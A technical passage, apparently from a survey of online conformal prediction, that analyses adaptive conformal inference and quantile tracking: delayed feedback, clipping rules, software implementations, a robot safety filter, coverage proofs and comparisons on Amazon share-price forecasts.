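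Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, compared DtACI and AgACI with Conformal PID, which adjusts the threshold directly instead of the level. They also tested PID-Expert, their weighted combination of several hundred versions of Conformal PID. DtACI and AgACI each used nine step sizes from 0.001 to 0.256. The data included the electricity demand of 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China, and hourly trips in Washington's bike-sharing scheme. The table gives coverage and mean interval width for these two datasets, with an average of six forecasting models, and for simulated data with a slowly drifting mean.

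| Method | Ordos demand (thousand kWh) | Bike trips per hour | Simulated drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 90.0%, 84.4 | 89.6%, 446.2 | 90.6%, 5.80 |
| AgACI | 90.1%, 84.5 | 90.0%, 461.9 | 90.3%, 5.69 |
| Conformal PID | 90.0%, 86.9 | 89.9%, 477.7 | 89.9%, 5.08 |
| PID-Expert | 90.0%, 84.0 | 89.6%, 446.1 | 89.7%, 4.98 |

On the real data, the combined ACI methods produced narrower intervals than Conformal PID, with widths close to those of PID-Expert. Their intervals were clearly wider under simulated drift, perhaps partly because both ACI methods converted levels into thresholds with a fixed standard normal distribution. A half-width of 3.29 then corresponds to a level of 0.001, and 3.89 to 0.0001. Once the outcomes have drifted that far, even the smallest step, which lowers the level by 0.0009 after a miss, is too coarse.

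The comparison provides little information about full sets. Liu, Kang and colleagues do not report the share of infinite intervals, and since all the mean widths are finite, no infinite interval can have entered the averages. Their version of AgACI also averages the levels rather than the interval ends. If two equally weighted copies have levels of −0.04 and 0.10, the average level is 0.03 and the interval is finite, so one copy below zero does not necessarily produce a full set.

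### Outcomes that arrive late

So far, ACI has learned the outcome of each round before choosing the next set. Forecasts for several rounds ahead do not allow this, and the delay lengthens the runs of full sets. Let d be the number of extra rounds before an outcome arrives, so that d = 0 is ordinary ACI. A simple version keeps a single level and uses each outcome when it becomes available:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_{t−d}).

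Suppose a miss has just taken the level below zero. The method now outputs full sets, but the outcomes that arrive over the next d rounds belong to earlier, finite sets and may all be misses. The level can therefore fall to −(d + 1)γ(1 − α) before the first guaranteed hit arrives. Each hit raises the level by γα, so recovery from there takes (d + 1)(1 − α)/α rounds. The method also outputs d full sets while the level is still falling. With α = 0.1 and d = 5, the longest run is 54 + 5 = 59 full sets, compared with nine without a delay.

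*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* uses a slightly different recursion,

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where the horizon τ equals d + 1. Each of its τ interleaved sequences is ordinary ACI, with at most (1 − α)/α full sets in succession. An unbroken run takes one set from each sequence in turn, so its maximum length is τ(1 − α)/α. For d = 5 that is 54, the same as above without the five sets during the fall. For forecasts made every minute for 40 minutes ahead, it is 360 full sets, or six hours.

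Splitting the sequence also delays the start of the run. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, each of the six sequences needs 23 misses, so the first full set comes after 138 consecutive misses, compared with 28 for a single level.

Day-ahead electricity prices have the same structure if each hour of the day has its own level. Each of the 24 levels then moves once a day and can stay below zero for nine days. If a price shock pushed all 24 levels below zero on the same day, the method would output 216 full sets in a row.

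The effect of a delay also depends on how long the errors remain correlated. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* therefore divides the delay by the time over which past errors stay informative. At a lag of ten rounds, the autocorrelation of an AR(1) process is 0.90 if φ = 0.99, but only 0.11 if φ = 0.8. A miss reported ten rounds late is therefore still useful in the first case but carries almost no information in the second. In the paper's simulations, this ratio accounted well for the performance of delayed ACI on AR(1) errors. It worked less well when the variance of the errors changed over time or when the data switched between regimes.

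## Clipping the level or the set

AgACI replaces infinity with a large number so that it can average several intervals. Many programs that run a single copy of ACI do something similar, usually called clipping, a name that covers three different operations. Projecting the level sets it to 0 whenever an update would take it below 0, and to 1 whenever an update would take it above 1. Capping at the largest past score leaves the level alone and limits the output set to labels that score no higher than that. Capping at a known limit cuts the set off at values the outcome cannot pass, such as the highest price a market allows.

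ACI's coverage proof uses two facts. The level stays within a fixed range, because a full prediction set always contains the true value, and the number of misses can be computed exactly from the level. Clipping can make either of these false.

### Projecting the level

A projected level stays between 0 and 1 by construction, but it no longer counts the misses exactly. If a miss would take the level from 0.1γ to −0.8γ, projection puts it at 0 instead, which erases 0.8 of a miss from the record. Let P be the total amount by which projection has raised the level so far. Ignoring the upper end, which the level almost never reaches, the sum of the updates becomes

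number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1} + P) / γ.

The difference between the two levels is still bounded, but P can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

It does so on the record-breaking sequence. If α = 0.1 and a level of 0 gives the full set, then a round at level 0 is a hit and raises the level to 0.1γ. The next set has a finite threshold, so it misses, and projection returns the level to 0. This cycle repeats forever, so the method misses half the time instead of one time in ten, whatever the step size. No sequence can give a higher long-run miss rate at this target, because two misses in a row require a level above 0.9γ before the first, and reaching that level from 0 takes ten hits.

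The result also depends on the convention for a level of exactly 0. The original convention gives infinite sets only when the level is below 0, so projection removes them altogether, and every set on the record-breaking sequence misses the true value.

### Capping at the largest past score

Suppose the program caps the set it outputs, counts the hits and misses of that capped set, and lets the level move freely. The count is exact again, but the level can fall without limit because a capped set can miss even at a negative level. On the record-breaking sequence, every set misses, so the level drops by 0.9γ each round.

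The effect outlasts the shift that caused it. With α = 0.1, each miss while the level is below zero takes nine hits to undo. After 100 such misses in a row, the level has fallen by 90γ and needs 900 hits to recover. The method outputs capped sets for those 900 rounds, even if the model is accurate again from the first one. Control engineers call this integrator windup. The miss rate over all 1,000 rounds is exactly 10%, although the first 100 sets all missed and most of the others were probably much wider than necessary.

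If the capped sets miss on less than a fraction α of rounds, the level drifts back up and the method meets its target coverage in the long run. If they miss more often, the level keeps falling. The method therefore meets its target only on data where using the capped set in every round would also meet it.

A program can avoid windup by counting the hits and misses of the set it would have output without the cap. Both facts in the proof then hold, but only for these uncapped sets, which the user never sees. On the record-breaking sequence, the program counts 90% coverage even though every set it outputs misses.

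### Capping at a known limit

Suppose a market allows prices between −€500 and €3,000. When the level is negative, the program outputs that range instead of the whole real line. No permitted price lies outside the range, so the set still always contains the price, and the proof holds unchanged. Susmann and colleagues similarly note that, for methods that adjust the width directly, a maximum width can easily cover all outcomes if they are bounded.

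The cap on the threshold must be large enough for the interval to reach both price limits. If the forecast is €50 and the score is the absolute error, the threshold must be at least 2,950 for the interval to include a price of €3,000. With a cap of 1,750, half the width of the permitted range, the interval would stop at €1,800. The program must also keep its limits up to date. If the market raises its maximum and the program keeps the old one, a price above the old maximum can cause a miss at a negative level, which makes windup possible.

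This kind of cap makes the set finite but no more informative. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues had such a cap, and ACI's intervals were still far too wide. In the price example, one full interval in every hundred would add €35 to the average length. The cap changes nothing for a classifier, since its full set is already finite.

### The Nile after 1898

A tutorial for the Python library tsbootstrap, *Adaptive conformal under distribution shift*, shows how much these choices can matter. The data are 100 years of the Nile's annual flow at Aswan, which dropped sharply around 1898. The forecast for every later year is the average flow over the 27 years before 1898, which also supply the calibration scores. The tutorial makes the case deliberately hard by never updating the forecast or the scores. With a target of 90%, a fixed threshold covers only 34% of the 73 later years. ACI with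 γ = 0.05 covers 86%, but 42 of its 73 intervals are infinite, which the tutorial describes as "the defined behaviour of the method, not a bug". Of the other 31 intervals, only 21 (68%) contain the true flow.

The flow record is public, so anyone can repeat the calculation with clipping. The cap here is the largest calibration score, an error of about 29.9 billion cubic metres.

| Rule | Misses in 73 years | Infinite intervals | Final level |
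|---|---|---|---|
| ACI without clipping | 10 | 42 | −0.035 |
| Projected level, 0 gives the full set | 19 | 16 | 0 |
| Projected level, 0 gives the largest calibration score | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped interval, counting its own misses | 25 | 0 | −0.785 |
| Capped interval, counting misses of the uncapped one | 25 | 0 | −0.035 |

Projection with full sets at level 0 removes more than half of the infinite intervals, but coverage falls from 86% to 74%. The three rules without infinite intervals each have 66% coverage but differ in their effect on the level. When the rule counts the capped interval's own misses, the level needs 157 hits in a row to return to zero, which takes 157 years on annual data.

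The cap does badly here partly because the calibration scores are never updated. A cap that included new errors would have risen to 642 after the very low flow of 1913, and an interval of that half-width would have contained every later flow in the record. Capping at the largest past score therefore does much less harm when errors jump once and then settle than when they keep growing.

### The case for clipping

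Practitioners often need a finite interval. A grid operator cannot hold infinite reserves, and a chart cannot show an infinite interval. In another example from the same tutorial, tsbootstrap draws infinite half-widths at 1.15 times the largest finite one, for display only. Clipping also makes average lengths finite, which users need to compare methods.

On ordinary data the loss of coverage is small. If the scores are exchangeable, the next one exceeds all of 500 past scores with probability at most 1/501, or 0.2%. An interval at the largest past score is therefore already far wider than a 90% target requires, and making it infinite adds at most 0.2 percentage points of coverage.

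If the program counts the misses of the uncapped set, the cap changes only the sets that would have been full, so it cannot reduce coverage by more than their share of all sets. In the simulations by Zaffran and colleagues, that share was negligible with the smaller step size but not with the larger one. The loss from projection is similarly limited when level 0 gives the full set. Each projection erases less than 0.9 of a miss at α = 0.1, so ten projections in 5,000 rounds raise the limit on the miss rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

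These reasons for clipping are good when the level rarely reaches zero. They are weaker after a shift, because one of them assumes exchangeable scores, and ACI was designed to work without that assumption. The extra misses also come right after a run of misses, when the user is most at risk. An infinite interval at least shows the user that the method has no useful threshold left, and capping hides this unless the program marks the rounds where it applied the cap.

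### What published software does

Programmers also clip because ordinary quantile functions reject levels outside their range. PUNCC, a Python library for conformal prediction, requires the level to be above 1/(n + 1) for n calibration scores and raises an error otherwise. With 500 scores, a level of 0.001 is too low.

The Python package adaptive-conformal-inference, a third-party implementation of Gibbs and Candès's method, projects the level by default. Its documentation recommends this setting for most users "to avoid invalid quantile levels". The 2021 coverage guarantee does not apply under this default.

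MAPIE also projects the level onto the range from 0 to 1 after every update, with no setting to turn this off. According to its documentation, a level of 0 gives an infinite set. MAPIE allows infinite bounds when it checks whether the last interval contained the observed value. By default, it does not allow them when the user requests an interval, and in that case it first checks the level against the number of calibration scores. The interval used to update the level can therefore differ from the one the user requests.

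tsbootstrap clips only a copy of the level, so the clipping does not affect the coverage proof. It uses the copy to look up the threshold and outputs an infinite interval if the copy is 0, but it uses the unclipped level in the update. The function reports only the clipped copy, so a plot of the reported levels shows a floor at 0 even when the stored level is negative.

The R package conformalForecast does not clip either. Its code, in *R/acp.R*, adds an infinite value to the past errors, records a hit whenever the level is 0 or below, and records a miss whenever it is 1 or above. By default it keeps separate levels for the lower and upper ends of the interval, each with half the target miss rate, so one end can be infinite while the other is finite. For a 90% interval, each end has a target miss rate of 5%, so in one-step forecasts a single excursion can last 19 rounds instead of nine. The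 default initial calibration set has ten errors, and 0.05 is less than 1/11, so a 90% interval starts out infinite at both ends.

Susmann and colleagues use the largest past score at a level of 0 in their R package, AdaptiveConformal, to avoid trivial intervals. They still quote the 2021 coverage bound, although their algorithm does not project the level. The bound is valid if levels below 0 give an infinite interval, but trivial intervals can then occur. If the largest past score is also used below 0, trivial intervals do not occur, but the record-breaking sequence violates the bound.

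### A robot that needs a finite set

A robot may have to act on a prediction set immediately, and an infinite set can be impossible to use. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies ACI to robots that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of an action. The prediction is a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what the robot's cameras and sensors should show next. A second learned function rates how safe each latent state is. If the world model is wrong, the robot may rate the safety of a state it will never reach.

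The score is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next observation. ACI uses past distances to set a radius q_t, and the robot searches the ball of that radius around its prediction for the least safe state. If that state's safety rating is too low, the robot follows a safety policy instead of taking the planned action.

Cao and Bansal state the ACI coverage bound only for a level updated "without clipping α_t", with an infinite threshold at levels of 0 and below. An infinite radius would make the robot search all latent states, including many that match no physical situation, so they cap the radius at q_max. When ACI's set is full, the robot searches the whole ball of radius q_max, its most cautious setting. It does the same at the start, when it has few past distances to use. Unlike an infinite price interval, a full set here still leads to a definite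 action.

The method counts misses against the uncapped radius q_t, so the 2021 bound holds for q_t but not for the ball that the robot actually searches. To cover the difference, Cao and Bansal choose q_max from a set of calibration runs. For each run they find the distance that only a share α_traj of its steps exceed. They then set q_max to the 1 − α_cal quantile of these distances. An error outside the capped ball must be larger than q_t or larger than q_max, so the two miss rates add up. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of misses over T steps is at most

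α + α_traj + r_T,

where r_T is the limit from the 2021 bound.

The cap weakens the guarantee considerably. In the experiments on a real robot arm, α was 0.2, both of the other rates were 0.25 and the step size was 0.05, which makes r_T equal to 17/T. The arm made 15 decisions per second, or 150 in ten seconds. Over those 150 steps, the bound on q_t alone limits misses to about 31% on any data, while the limit for the capped ball is about 56% and holds with a probability of only 75%. The capped limit also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal point out that the safety filter can violate this condition if its recovery movements do not occur in the calibration runs.

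The cap may matter less in practice than these limits suggest. With α = 0.2, the level stays below zero for at most four steps at a time, or about a quarter of a second. The method also performed well in tests where the arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method. These results support the filter as a whole rather than the coverage bound, and Cao and Bansal state that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

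## Quantile tracking on bounded scores

Clipping changes the sets that ACI outputs but leaves the cause of the full sets in place, which is that ACI looks up its threshold among the past scores. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, skip the lookup and move the threshold itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

Quantile tracking raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after a miss and lowers it by ηα after a hit. Suppose the temperature model has a threshold of 3.2 °C, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.45. A miss raises the threshold to 3.605 °C, and a hit lowers it to 3.155 °C. As in ACI, one miss cancels nine hits.

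### The update as gradient descent

The rule comes from the quantile loss, the asymmetric loss that Bhatnagar and colleagues use to measure regret. For a threshold q and a score s, the loss is

(1 − α)(s − q) if s > q, and α(q − s) if s ≤ q.

If the scores come from a continuous distribution, the slope of the expected loss with respect to q is

α · P(s ≤ q) − (1 − α) · P(s > q) = P(s ≤ q) − (1 − α).

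This is zero when a fraction 1 − α of the scores lies at or below q, so the threshold that minimizes the expected loss has coverage 1 − α.

Online gradient descent takes one step downhill after every round, using only the latest loss. The slope of that loss is −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a hit, or α − err_t in both cases. Subtracting η times the slope from q_t gives the update above. (At s = q the loss has a kink and no single slope. The rule treats this case as a hit.)

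The slope is therefore the negative of the round's coverage error, and if the slopes average to zero, the miss rate equals α. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) studies this property for general losses and shows that the average gradient approaches zero under gradient descent with a constant step size, provided that the iterates stay bounded or grow slowly. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) derives the coverage guarantee of quantile tracking as a special case. The remaining step is to prove that the threshold stays bounded.

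### Why the miss rate approaches the target

Assume that every score lies between −b and b and that the threshold starts at zero.

1. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives q_{T+1} = η(number of misses − αT).
2. If the threshold is at b or above, no score can exceed it. The round is a hit and the threshold falls. From below b, one miss raises it by η(1 − α), so it never exceeds b + η(1 − α).
3. If the threshold is below −b, every score exceeds it. The round is a miss and the threshold rises. From −b or above, one hit lowers it by ηα, so it never falls below −b − ηα.
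4. The threshold is therefore never further than b + η from zero. Dividing the equation in step 1 by ηT gives

|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (b + η) / (ηT).

The argument requires no assumption about the data beyond the bound b on the scores. The update does not contain b, so a user can run the method without knowing it, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani stress. The miss rate is still guaranteed to approach α, but without knowing b the user cannot calculate how close it must be after a given number of rounds. If the scores are unbounded, steps 2 and 3 fail.

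For scores between 0 and B, the same reasoning bounds the coverage error by (B + η)/(ηT) for any starting threshold in that range. With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the bound is 21/T, or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds.

### ACI as quantile tracking on ranks

ACI follows the same rule on a different scale. Define the rank of a score as the share of past scores below it. Apart from ties, ACI misses exactly when the rank of the true label's score exceeds 1 − α_t. Its update, rewritten for 1 − α_t, is

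1 − α_{t+1} = 1 − α_t + γ(err_t − α).

ACI is quantile tracking with the rank as the score and 1 − α_t as the threshold. Its coverage guarantee holds even when the original scores are unbounded, because ranks always lie between 0 and 1.

The drawback is that the top of the scale is always close. With α = 0.1, ACI's quantile level starts at 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1 before reaching 1, however far the true scores may lie above the past ones. In the temperature model with γ = 0.1, two misses in a row raise ACI's threshold from 3.2 to 4.5 and then to infinity. Under quantile tracking with η = 0.45, two misses raise the threshold from 3.2 to 3.605 and then to 4.01. Past scores are sparse in the tail, so equal steps in rank produce increasingly large steps in score towards it, and the last step is infinite.

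The difference matters most when scores rise slowly. Quantile tracking can set the threshold above every past score, so a run of record scores no longer forces full sets. Bastani and colleagues simulated 5,283 scores rising from 0 to 0.5. On these scores, quantile tracking with η = 0.05 and a starting threshold of zero would keep the threshold within 0.045 of the current score. By the equation in step 1, it would miss about 10.2% of the time, and its average width would be about 0.54, close to MVP's 0.526 and far below ACI's 1.839.

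### Full sets at the upper bound

In quantile tracking, the prediction set contains every possible label once the threshold reaches the upper bound of the scores, and step 2 of the proof depends on this. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani write that quantile tracking, unlike ACI, "does not return infinite sets after a sequence of miscoverage events". This is true in the sense that the threshold stays finite.

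If a classifier's score is one minus the probability of the label, scores lie between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. If the threshold starts at 0.8, five misses in a row raise it to 0.845, 0.89, 0.935, 0.98 and then 1.025, which produces a full set. Five hits then bring the threshold down to 1, where the set is still full because no score exceeds 1. A sixth hit lowers it to 0.995, and the set then excludes any label with a probability below 0.5%.

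The threshold returns to 0.8 after 45 hits in all, and most of the sets along the way are large. A set can also contain every label before the threshold reaches 1. The threshold is 0.98 after only four misses, and the set is already full if the model gives each label a probability of at least 2%, as it might for a blurred photograph with ten candidate labels.

As with ACI, full prediction sets caused by a threshold at or above the score bound can occur for at most nine rounds in a row when α = 0.1, whatever the step size.

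On some data, full sets make up most of the output. Suppose a wildlife camera photographs only a new species, and the classifier always ranks that species last. The true label then has the highest score, so any threshold high enough to include it also includes every other label. Since the method must include the true label in 90% of rounds in the long run, 90% of its sets are full. Only a better model or a different score could avoid this.

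### Empty sets

The opposite failure, an empty prediction set, occurs when the threshold is below the score of every label. For an interval around a forecast, this happens only when the threshold is negative. The set then necessarily misses the true value, and the miss normally brings the threshold back above zero immediately. In the classifier example, the threshold can't fall below −0.005, and one miss raises it to at least 0.04.

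Classifiers can produce empty sets at positive thresholds too. Suppose a long series of sharp photographs has lowered the threshold to 0.02, and then blurred ones arrive on which the most probable label has probability 0.4, so the lowest score is 0.6. The set stays empty for 13 rounds, until the threshold reaches 0.605.

A very accurate classifier makes empty sets unavoidable. Every non-empty set contains the model's top label, because that label has the lowest score. If the top label is correct on 99% of rounds, non-empty sets can miss on at most 1% of rounds. The method must miss on 10%, so at least 9% of its sets are empty. A program could output the top label instead of an empty set, which can only increase coverage, but it should still update the threshold as if the set had been empty. If it counted the replacement sets as hits, the threshold would drift downwards without limit, which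 is windup in the other direction.

Both kinds of trivial set recur even on well-behaved data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with a constant step size, the chance of covering the next label is exactly 0 on infinitely many rounds and exactly 1 on infinitely many others. Their result assumes independent draws from one distribution, a fixed score function and a rational α.

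The upper half of the proof uses runs of extreme scores. In the classifier example, 23 misses in a row raise the threshold from its lowest possible value to above 1. Independent draws will eventually produce 23 scores in a row from the top 1% of the distribution, or from any smaller top share. During such a run, either the threshold is at some point high enough to cover nearly all scores, or all 23 rounds are misses and the threshold reaches the bound.

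The theorem does not establish how often trivial sets occur. If the true labels' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each score roughly equals the fraction of scores below it, so quantile tracking with η = 0.05 behaves like ACI with γ = 0.05. In simulations by Zaffran and colleagues, about 1% of ACI's intervals were infinite at that step size when autocorrelation was weakest.

### A step size in the units of the score

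Unlike ACI's step size, η has units. If the temperature model switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, every error grows by a factor of 1.8, and η must grow by the same factor. A step of 0.05 is reasonable for probabilities but far too small for share prices in the hundreds.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani therefore set η to 0.1 times the highest score in a recent window, and report that this usually works well. For the temperature model, whose largest error is 4.5, this rule gives the η = 0.45 used above. They warn that very large steps make the sets volatile and that very small steps may be too slow for rapid changes.

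Quantile tracking can respond slowly to a large shift because each miss raises the threshold by a finite step. Suppose the temperature errors jump to 20 °C and stay there. With η fixed at 0.45, the threshold takes 42 misses to rise from 3.2 °C to 20 °C. Under the heuristic, the first large error raises η to 2, so each miss adds 1.8 °C and the threshold catches up after ten misses. ACI with γ = 0.1 would give infinite intervals after two. The heuristic also reacts to isolated errors. A single error of 100 °C sets η to 10, and every miss adds 9 °C to the threshold until that error leaves the window.

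Steadily rising scores cause a lasting shortfall in coverage. If the scores rise by g per round and the threshold keeps pace, the miss rate is about α + g/η, by the equation in step 1. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani ran the method on a simulated sequence of noisy, increasing scores with a target of 90%. Coverage was 73.5%, 81.5%, 88.2% and 89.2% for multipliers of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The shortfalls are almost inversely proportional to the multiplier, as the formula predicts. The default of 0.1 is clearly too small for this sequence.

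The heuristic also complicates the guarantee, because the proof assumes a constant η. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a bound for arbitrary positive step sizes and scores between 0 and B:

|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (B + η_max)/T · (1/η_1 + Σ |1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1}|),

where the sum runs from round 2 to round T. The bound shrinks to zero if the step size changes rarely. If the highest recent score keeps going up and down, the sum can grow in proportion to T, and the bound then promises nothing in the long run.

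### Decaying step sizes

A constant step keeps the threshold moving even when it is already correct. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates let the step shrink instead, for example as η_t = t^(−0.6). For any step sizes that never increase, the bound simplifies to

(B + η_1) / (η_T · T).

With B = 1 and this schedule, the worst-case bound equals 2/T^0.4, or about 5 percentage points after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.2 percentage points for a constant step of 0.05. The guarantee is weaker, but the threshold can now converge. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the score function is fixed, and the correct threshold q* is unique, then q_t converges to q* with probability one. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the threshold can move any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the random movements die out. For continuous scores, the chance of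 coverage on each round then approaches 1 − α. The result extends to a model that keeps learning, as long as the distribution of its scores converges.

As the threshold converges to q*, its random movement eventually stops producing full and empty sets. A set can still be full or empty at q* itself, as with the very accurate classifier. Early rounds can also produce such sets, because the step size t^(−0.6) starts at 1, the whole range of a probability score. If the threshold starts at 0.8, a miss on the first round raises it to 1.7, and the next 31 sets are full. A smaller first step would avoid this.

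The shrinking step also makes the threshold slow to adapt to late shifts. By round 10,000 the step is down to 0.004, and raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 takes 42 misses, compared with four at η = 0.05. One remedy is to reset the step to a large value after ten misses or 30 hits in a row.

The experiments compare the decaying schedule with a constant step of 0.05, with α = 0.1. One uses 45,000 shuffled photographs from ImageNet, and another uses electricity demand in New South Wales. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates estimated the chance of coverage on each round by applying the current threshold to held-out data. The estimated chance swung widely on both datasets with the constant step. It was much steadier with the decaying step and, on ImageNet, stayed close to 90%.

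Coverage over moving windows of 1,000 rounds looked better with the constant step. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates attribute this to overcorrection, in which the method responds to several chance misses in a row with an overly wide set that is certain to contain the outcome. Full sets likewise kept ACI's local coverage steady on the record-breaking sequence.

On about 3,000 series from M4, a varied collection of time series, 1.1% of sets were infinite with a constant step, 0.7% with a decaying step and 0.5% with resets, compared with 3.7% for DtACI. Coverage was close to 90% with the constant and decaying steps but 88.5% with resets, so lower coverage accounts for part of the reduction with resets.

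### Using the size of the error

Quantile tracking treats a near miss and a wild miss alike. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, add a term that depends on the distance between the score and the threshold:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η[err_t − α + (s_t − q_t) · f′(s_t − q_t)].

Here f is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, usually f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−cx)), and f′ is its slope. The term comes from replacing the jump in the quantile loss with f and then differentiating. The update keeps err_t unsmoothed because smoothing it too made the sets too wide.

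With c = 1, as in the main experiments, the extra term peaks at about 0.22, when the score and threshold are about 1.5 units apart. For α = 0.1, it can increase the upward step after a miss from 0.9η to 1.12η, and the downward step after a hit from 0.1η to 0.32η. Its main effect is therefore to shrink overly wide intervals faster. At a distance of 10 units the term is practically zero, which protects the threshold against outliers, but the threshold also responds no faster to a very large jump than it would without the term.

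The extra term weakens the coverage guarantee, because the threshold no longer keeps an exact count of the misses. In the long run, with a constant step, the miss rate differs from α by the average of the extra term with its sign reversed. Wu and colleagues prove two results for scores between 0 and B:

- With arbitrary step sizes, the distance from α is at most the bound for plain quantile tracking plus a constant that does not shrink with T. The constant is proportional to the steepest slope of f. For scores between 0 and 1, c = 1 and η = 0.05, it is more than 25 percentage points. A flatter curve reduces it, but also reduces the extra term.
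- With a constant step larger than 2B/α (when 1/α is a whole number) and a sufficiently flat curve, at most one round in any 1/α is a miss. For α = 0.1 and B = 1, the step must exceed 20. The proof shows that a single miss then lifts the threshold above every possible score for the next nine rounds, so this guarantee rests entirely on full sets.

The short intervals in the experiments rule out steps of that size, so neither result explains why coverage there was close to 90%. The table shows coverage and average interval width with an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the previous three. The simulated data contain two abrupt changes. In the cutoff version, the extra term applies only when the error is larger than the range of recent scores.

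| Data | Constant step | Decaying step | Error-quantified | With cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon share price | 89.9%, 19.10 | 89.7%, 20.23 | 89.5%, 17.12 | 89.3%, 16.91 |
| Google share price | 90.7%, 33.76 | 90.2%, 46.53 | 89.7%, 19.95 | 89.7%, 19.84 |
| Electricity demand (scaled to 0–1) | 90.0%, 0.133 | 90.1%, 0.122 | 90.0%, 0.117 | 90.2%, 0.118 |
| Simulated changes | 89.9%, 8.39 | 90.0%, 8.26 | 89.9%, 8.17 | 89.9%, 8.14 |

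The error-quantified intervals are narrower throughout, sometimes with slightly lower coverage. But Wu and colleagues scaled the step to the recent range of scores only for their own methods, not for the constant-step and decaying versions. Much of the gain may come from this scaling. The intervals in the cutoff column are about as narrow, even though the cutoff version switches off the extra term as long as the threshold lies within the range of recent scores, which leaves just quantile tracking with a scaled step.

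Du, Luo and Aickelin (2026), in *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting*, object that the method makes too little use of the size of the error. They measure the error relative to the range of recent scores, so that large errors produce large corrections. To damp the movement, they subtract a second term based on the ordinary quantile of the recent scores. On three simulated and five real datasets, they report shorter intervals than existing methods in most cases, with coverage near the target. Their coverage bound contains a constant that does not shrink with time. They regard this constant as a worst case, far above the bias seen in practice, and as acceptable in exchange for more stable intervals.

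## Share-price and electricity-demand forecasts compared

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared quantile tracking with ACI on share prices, electricity demand, temperatures in Delhi and artificial scores, with a coverage target of 90%. They used four forecasting models: an autoregressive model (which uses the previous three values), the Theta model (a trend line combined with exponential smoothing), Prophet (a trend plus seasonal patterns) and a Transformer (a type of neural network).

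### Amazon's share price

The main comparison uses Amazon's daily opening price, with each model refitted every day. The paper gives the period as 2006 to 2014, but its charts run to 2018 and show about 3,000 trading days, which is closer to twelve years than nine. The models forecast the logarithm of the price, but the charts show the intervals on the price scale, so the interval sizes below are apparently in dollars.

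The default step sizes are γ = 0.005 for ACI and 0.1 times the highest recent score for the tracker. A second run increases γ to 0.1 and the tracker's multiplier to 0.5. The table omits ACI's average set size because it is infinite in every row.

| Forecaster and steps | ACI coverage | ACI median size | Tracker coverage | Tracker median size | Tracker average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, default | 89.4% | 13.4 | 89.4% | 13.3 | 17.6 |
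| Theta, default | 89.5% | 12.8 | 89.4% | 13.1 | 17.8 |
| Prophet, default | 90.4% | 50.7 | 88.8% | 37.3 | 51.7 |
| Transformer, default | 90.6% | 61.9 | 88.7% | 44.3 | 70.4 |
| Autoregressive, larger | 90.0% | ∞ | 89.8% | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| Theta, larger | 90.0% | ∞ | 89.6% | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| Prophet, larger | 90.1% | 60.6 | 89.7% | 31.9 | 42.6 |
| Transformer, larger | 90.2% | 46 | 89.7% | 35.5 | 54.2 |

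With the autoregressive model and default steps, the two methods look almost identical except in their averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues don't report how many of ACI's sets were infinite, but the reported size quantiles limit the possible share. With the autoregressive model, 95% of the sets were no longer than 49.9, so at most about 5% were infinite. With Prophet and the Transformer, the 90% quantile was finite and the 95% quantile was infinite, so between 5% and 10% of the sets were infinite.

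The larger steps brought ACI's coverage to within 0.2 percentage points of the target with every forecaster. They also made at least half of its prediction sets infinite with the autoregressive and Theta models, and between a quarter and a half with the other two.

The share is so high partly because the scores are signed errors and the method sets the upper and lower ends of each interval separately. If each end has half the target miss rate, as in the R package conformalForecast, each level starts at 0.05. With γ = 0.1, a single miss lowers it to −0.045, and that end is then infinite for nine rounds. With γ = 0.005, it takes 11 misses in a row to push the level below zero.

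Suppose every miss occurs at a level of 0.05. Each end then misses once every 20 rounds and is infinite in nine of those 20. If the two ends move independently, about 70% of intervals have at least one infinite end.

Larger steps increased the average size of the tracker's sets by more than half with the autoregressive and Theta models, but reduced it with Prophet and the Transformer. The last two made much larger errors on this series, and the errors came in runs, which is probably why faster adjustment helped. At the default step, the tracker missed up to six days in a row with Prophet and nine with the Transformer. At the larger step, it missed at most three in a row with either model.

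### Clipped ACI on the same series

Angelopoulos and colleagues also ran a version of ACI that caps each set at the largest score so far, which makes every set finite but loses the coverage guarantee. The captions of the two results tables appear to be swapped, because the table labelled as using the default steps repeats the tracker's results for the larger steps, and vice versa. This section therefore uses the tracker's results, not the captions, to identify which steps each table used.

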